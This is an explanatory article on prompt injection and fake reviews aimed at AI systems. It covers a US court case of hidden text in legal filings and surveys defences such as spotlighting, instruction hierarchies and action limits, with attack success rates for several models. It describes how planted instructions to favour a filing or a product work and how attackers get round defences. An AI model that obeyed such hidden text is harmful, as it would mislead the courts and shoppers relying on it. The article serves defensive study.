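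Judge Walter Spader Jr. noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the filings on paper, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026). On 31 July he warned Elliott about concealed text and set a hearing for 4 August. Elliott nevertheless hid more text in later filings, including jokes and a link to a SpongeBob video.

The attempt could not have influenced the court's software, because the Connecticut courts don't use AI to review filings. But lawyers often run an opponent's documents through AI tools, as Harris Beach Murtha points out, so the hidden text could have biased a summary prepared for the defence. There is no evidence that it did. For *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, 404 Media gave ChatGPT the motion and asked for a decision, and it produced one against Elliott. When asked about hidden instructions,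 ChatGPT replied that it had noticed and ignored them. This was a single test, and the motion may have been too weak to succeed even with a model that followed the hidden text.

Elliott said the text was an audit of whether the court used AI. The objection to the "lazy reviewers" defence applies here too. An instruction to agree with the filing is a poor test for AI, because a judge who found the argument convincing could also have ruled in its favour. If the instruction had worked, it would also have biased the decision. Spader rejected Elliott's explanation.

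He found no earlier US decision on the practice and looked to Brazil, where a labour court had fined two lawyers for hiding text in a petition. The text told the court's AI to review the petition but not challenge it, as Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) explains. Another Brazilian court, in Bahia, sanctioned a lawyer after its AI system, Galileu, detected a similar attempt, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). Unlike the Connecticut court, both Brazilian courts had AI systems that could have read the hidden text.

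On 6 August Spader ruled that Elliott had violated the duty of candour and the rule requiring anyone who files a document to certify that it is made in good faith. He wrote that the attempt's failure did not excuse it, comparing it to a hidden lie that the intended victim never reads. He let the lawsuit continue but withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now bring all filings to the clerk's office on paper.

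Elliott told 404 Media that this would not stop someone from hiding pale grey text in a document that the court later scans. That is true of grey text, but white text disappears when the document is printed, because the printer uses no ink for white.

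## What the defences stop and what they miss

Software can remove most hidden instructions, such as those in white text on a white background, by giving a model only the words a person could see. This doesn't stop fake reviews, which are visible to people. Most other defences also miss them, because they reduce the risk that a model will obey instructions in outside text but don't make it any less likely to believe false claims.

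### Before the model: comparing visible and extracted text

The software opens a web page in a browser, or turns a document into pictures, and works out which words are visible. It compares these with the words the file converter extracted, then deletes any that aren't visible or alerts someone. It doesn't need to understand the text, so it can catch hidden commands and keywords in any language. The visibility check and the text extraction must use the same copy of the page, since a site that uses cloaking may send a different one the second time.

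Honest websites also hide text. Google prohibits text that is off-screen, behind an image or the same colour as its background, but allows tabs, expandable sections, slideshows, pop-up hints and text for screen readers. If the Ostrel page lists the lid's materials under a closed tab, a program that deletes everything invisible will delete the list. Flagging hidden text instead preserves it, but somebody then has to check the flags. Even on résumés, about one in seven flags from hireEZ's cheaper detector was a false alarm.

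Other filters check the wording. Meta's Prompt Guard 86M detects malicious prompts in languages including French, Hindi and Thai, according to Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection*. But filters of this kind can miss hidden keywords, as most of the general-purpose detectors tested on hireEZ's résumés did.

A perplexity filter removes text that a language model finds hard to predict. It can catch the gibberish that some automated attacks produce, but Zhang and colleagues found that it fails on planted comments. They compared 300 user-generated snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones of similar length. The planted text was slightly more predictable than the ordinary text, so the filter would have discarded more ordinary snippets than planted ones. Flagging unusually predictable text instead would help little. Given one snippet of each kind, the best of three measures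 would pick out the planted one 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A developer could also have an LLM judge each snippet before the main model reads it. In the three research agents that Zhang and colleagues studied, screening only user-generated content would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, and screening every page would increase it by 33% to 61%. They calculated these increases but did not test how many planted comments the LLM would catch. But Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* lists this screening among the defences that the researchers tried without success.

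### In the model: marking outside text

Spotlighting changes outside text so that the model can recognise it more easily. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, described three versions:

- delimiting, which puts a marker before and after the text
- datamarking, which replaces every space with a special character
- encoding, which converts the text into a code that the model decodes as it reads

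In each case, the developer also tells the model never to obey the marked text. The researchers, from Microsoft, tested these methods on 1,000 documents that each contained an order to reply with a single keyword. With no defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed in more than half of the summarising trials. A warning alone made almost no difference, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking lowered it to 3.1% and encoding to zero.

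Datamarking didn't harm GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on four standard language tests. Encoding harmed it badly, though GPT-4 still performed well with encoded text. These are old models, and the attacks were simple and didn't adapt to the defence. An attacker who learns which delimiters a developer uses can include them in the planted text. Microsoft still lists spotlighting among its defences, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

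### Training a model to rank its instructions

An instruction hierarchy ranks the operator's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in retrieved text. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this ranking. For web browsing, they had another model insert instructions into search results, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the answer it would have given without them. One of the other model's attacks was a polite request for a link to a particular website, which is what many sellers want. The trained model resisted attacks much better but sometimes refused harmless requests.

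OpenAI researchers later stated the hierarchy as a formal rule. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start with B₀, the set of all possible answers, and go through the sources of instructions from the most trusted to the least. If Cᵢ is the set of answers that satisfy source *i*, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't

The model therefore follows a less trusted instruction only when it is compatible with the more trusted ones. Suppose a user asks for a three-sentence kettle recommendation. An instruction on a web page to print random numbers is incompatible with that request, so the model should ignore it. But the model could follow an instruction to put the Ostrel first and still give a three-sentence recommendation, so a literal reading of the rule would let the page's owner choose which kettle the model recommends.

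Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that a model should ignore every instruction on a web page. A developer could also state that recommendations must be impartial. Without such a rule, the hierarchy is better suited to stopping sabotage than favouritism. This may be one reason the openly published llms.txt directives described earlier still influenced answers.

To train GPT-5 Mini, Guo and colleagues had an attacking model keep inventing new conflicts and used a short program to check each response. Across 16 tests, the trained model resisted an average of 94.1% of attacks, up from 84.1%. When people adapted their attacks to the model, it resisted 88.2%, up from 63.8%, so about one attack in eight still worked. The training made the model slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

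Researchers are still refining the method. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds training examples from pairs of conflicting text-processing tasks and runs a program for each task to produce the right and wrong responses.

### Training on attacks, and how current models do

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks and rewards it for resisting them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind researchers used it on Gemini 2.5. The training made the model harder to attack without noticeably reducing its performance on other tasks. The researchers also found that models that are better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, and that small changes to an attack could defeat many defences that had done well on a fixed set of tests. They concluded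 that training isn't enough on its own.

Their main test counted an attack as successful if the model called a function that leaked private data. A developer can check for that automatically, but it is much harder to score whether a summary is slightly too favourable.

Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded much more often when attackers could try repeatedly. Strong attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rates are lower, so some targets must have been much harder to attack than others. The 63% rate is still more relevant than the 4.7% rate for a seller who can keep editing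 a page.

The later Opus 5 did better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

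OpenAI's August 2026 figures for three versions of GPT-5.6 are similar. Attacks through outside content succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time on average, compared with about 0.05% for attacks typed directly to the Sol version, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The companies use different attacks, so these numbers can't be used to rank their models. In spring 2026 Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one and Google for none, according to a comparison by VentureBeat.

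All of these tests measure whether a model follows an injected instruction. A model could ignore every such instruction and still recommend LocalGems, the invented travel company, because a fake review called its competitors unsafe.

### Around the model: limits on actions

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, is designed to limit the damage if outside text fools a model. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts the values the plan needs, such as a price. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and blocks any action that the rules don't allow with data from that source. Microsoft's FIDES also controls how information flows through an agent. PYMNTS describes it as a deterministic way to prevent indirect prompt injection.

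Suppose a user tells an assistant to buy the best travel kettle under $60 from a particular shop. A hidden instruction to send the money elsewhere fails because the plan already specifies the shop. But the plan also requires the model to read the reviews and name the best kettle. If a review misleads the model into choosing the Ostrel, the software will buy it from the approved shop for under $60 without breaking any rule.

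When the user only wants a summary, the summary is the permitted output, so there is no action to block. The software can verify that the summary came from the reviews but not that it represents them fairly.

Developers can narrow the model's task. For example, when comparing kettles, the model could record each one's boiling time and how many reviews mention a leak, and leave the ranking to ordinary software. A hidden command then couldn't change the ranking directly, but it could still make the model record a wrong number, and fake reviews would still distort the counts. Users would also lose any useful detail the model wasn't set up to record.

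Limiting what an assistant can do helps when the manipulation requires an action. For example, Microsoft warns that instructions hidden in documents can write to an assistant's memory. Software could require the user's approval before saving anything from a document.

### At the source: trusted sites and independent accounts

An AI search service can avoid some planted content by choosing where it looks. ChatGPT seems to have moved in this direction in 2026, as it increasingly uses "site:" searches, which return results only from a named website or type of site. In Search Engine Journal's *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries*, Lily Ray cites data from the analytics company Peec AI, in which such searches rose from 0.3% to about 23% of ChatGPT's queries when version 5.6 became the default. Another analyst found them in 64% of queries, but collected the data through OpenAI's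 developer interface.

Product pages now make up 16% of the pages ChatGPT retrieves, more than listicles, the format GEO agencies favour. Ray thinks OpenAI is partly trying to filter out spam, but acknowledges that the reason may be that searching a few familiar sites is cheaper and faster.

This approach has two weaknesses. First, ChatGPT sometimes guesses the wrong web address for a lesser-known company. It repeatedly searched census.com for a start-up whose real site is getcensus.com, and anyone could have bought the unused address and published false prices there. Second, ChatGPT tends to search Reddit for opinions and the maker's own site for specifications. For a question about a leaking lid, the "trusted" sources may be a forum where anyone can post and a page that the Ostrel company wrote.

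Excluding user-generated content altogether lowers report quality only slightly, at least by automatic measures. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight platforms in Co-STORM, the number of pages retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, but the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. That score came from a model that mostly rates how well a report reads, so it may not reflect the loss of customers' first-hand experience. Blocking these platforms also doesn't exclude articles that agencies pay news sites to publish.

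Requiring support from several sources works only if the sources are independent. *ChatGPT Changed How It Picks Sources*, an analysis of ChatGPT's network traffic, found that pages from one domain share a single place in the list of citations. A company therefore can't fill the list with 20 pages from its own site, but it can still use 20 accounts on different platforms. Tang and colleagues recommend that AI services treat near-identical articles and pages from coordinated accounts as one source.

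The researchers also recommend screening accounts instead of articles. This could work well because most of the accounts exist to publish promotions. Of the Chinese network's main Bilibili accounts, 68% published a paid promotion as their first article, and 96% published one within 90 days of their first article. About 6% of the accounts analysed (116) published more than a quarter of all the promotions, so removing them would have a disproportionate effect.

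But agencies can replace accounts. More than half of the Bilibili accounts that joined the network in 2025 had published no promotions in the 60 days before the researchers' snapshot, while new ones kept joining. The rules for detecting coordination can also catch legitimate publishers, and initially flagged 51 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored articles. The rules have little to detect when a small company posts one fake review from one account.

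### What the search companies prohibit

A site that breaks Google's spam policies, which now cover AI answers, may rank lower or disappear from the results. The policies prohibit hidden text and publishing many pages mainly to influence rankings, whether a person or an AI writes them.

Enforcement is likely to lag behind. Google introduced its policy on "site reputation abuse" in March 2024, began enforcing it by hand that May and was still developing automatic detection in 2025, according to PPC Land (2026). The policy covers outsiders' content that a site publishes mainly to exploit its own good ranking, but exempts forums and comment sections. Search Engine Journal reports that Google began a spam update in June 2026 but has not said how it will detect manipulation of AI answers. Penalising a whole site for a planted comment would also be a poor response, since the site's owner may be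 a victim too.

Microsoft has had a rule against prompt injection for longer. In July 2024 it warned site owners that trying to inject prompts into Bing's language models could get their sites demoted or removed from the results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024). In February 2026 it expanded the warning into a section on AI manipulation and extended the guidelines to Copilot's answers.

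According to Search Engine Journal, the new guidelines recognise GEO as a legitimate practice but prohibit language engineered to trigger citations. The line between legitimate GEO and prohibited language is unclear, because Microsoft recommends stating facts directly and putting key information near the top of a page, and a site owner might do both to be cited.

According to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* FAQ, any public website can appear in ChatGPT search. The FAQ explains how to allow OpenAI's crawler to access a site but contains no spam rules, although OpenAI may well have some elsewhere.

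Google's penalties could protect ChatGPT users indirectly if ChatGPT relies on Google's results, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Search Engine Journal reports that about 75% of results in one sample from ChatGPT's paid "thinking" mode came from scraped Google pages. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT citations change when hidden search pipelines switch* describes another test in which OpenAI's own index was the main source 88.1% of the time.

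### At the decision: human review

A person who reads only the model's answer is unlikely to notice a planted recommendation. Zhang and colleagues scored how similar manipulated reports were to clean reports on the same question, with 1 as the maximum. Co-STORM's reports averaged 0.86, compared with 0.72 for clean reports on different questions about the same topic. The attack changed so little that the rest of the report looked normal. Following the citations may not help either, because a planted page will confirm the claim the model took from it. According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft's Bing team has also warned that early retrieval errors can compound in ways no human reviewer would catch in real time.

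Reviewers do better with the original material. An employer can have a recruiter read the visible version of each shortlisted résumé and compare it with the model's reasons for selecting it. A shop can check the summary's account of a fault against the share of reviews that mention it. Both checks take time, so organisations will be tempted to reserve them for borderline cases.

Extra checks near a cut-off catch small effects, such as a hidden keyword that lifts an applicant from eleventh place to tenth when ten get interviews, but they can miss the largest ones. In the IT support experiment, a command moved a less experienced applicant from about eighth place to first, well away from any borderline. If an employer plans to interview three people out of 300, checking all three takes little work and would catch this applicant. Similarly, an advertisement checker that sends only doubtful cases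 to people can miss advertisements that manipulate it into a confident approval. Reviewing a random sample of the approved advertisements would find some of these.

### A hidden command and a fake review

Suppose the Ostrel company hides a line on its kettle's product page telling any AI to rank the kettle first and leave out that it leaks. It also posts a visible review in which an invented customer claims to have used the kettle for eight months without the lid ever leaking. An assistant with all of these defences reads the page.

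| Defence | Hidden command | Fake review |
|---|---|---|
| Visible-text comparison | Removes it | Keeps it, since shoppers can see it |
| Spotlighting and training | Model probably ignores it | No command to ignore |
| Limits on actions | Block purchases or memory entries, but not a biased summary | No forbidden action to block |
| Account checks | Don't apply to the company's own page | May catch a new or coordinated account |
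| Independent corroboration | Adds no evidence | Discounts one review, but less so several |
| Human review of the page | Invisible unless the software flags it | Looks like any other review |

If the defences fail independently and defence *i* stops a share *cᵢ* of attempts, the share that gets through all of them is

(1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂) × … × (1 − *cₙ*)

Suppose the comparison removes 90% of hidden commands and the model ignores 97% of the rest. Then 0.1 × 0.03, or 0.3%, get through. Neither defence stops any fake reviews. If account checks remove 60% of those, 40% remain, and adding more defences against hidden commands would not change that. These rates are invented, and real defences may share weaknesses that let more commands through.

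The company can also make up for removed reviews by posting more. In the earlier example, about three fakes were enough to push the leak out of the summary of a product with 20 reviews. If 40% of fakes survived, the company would need to post about eight, and the plan would fail if the shop noticed that they were connected and removed them all.
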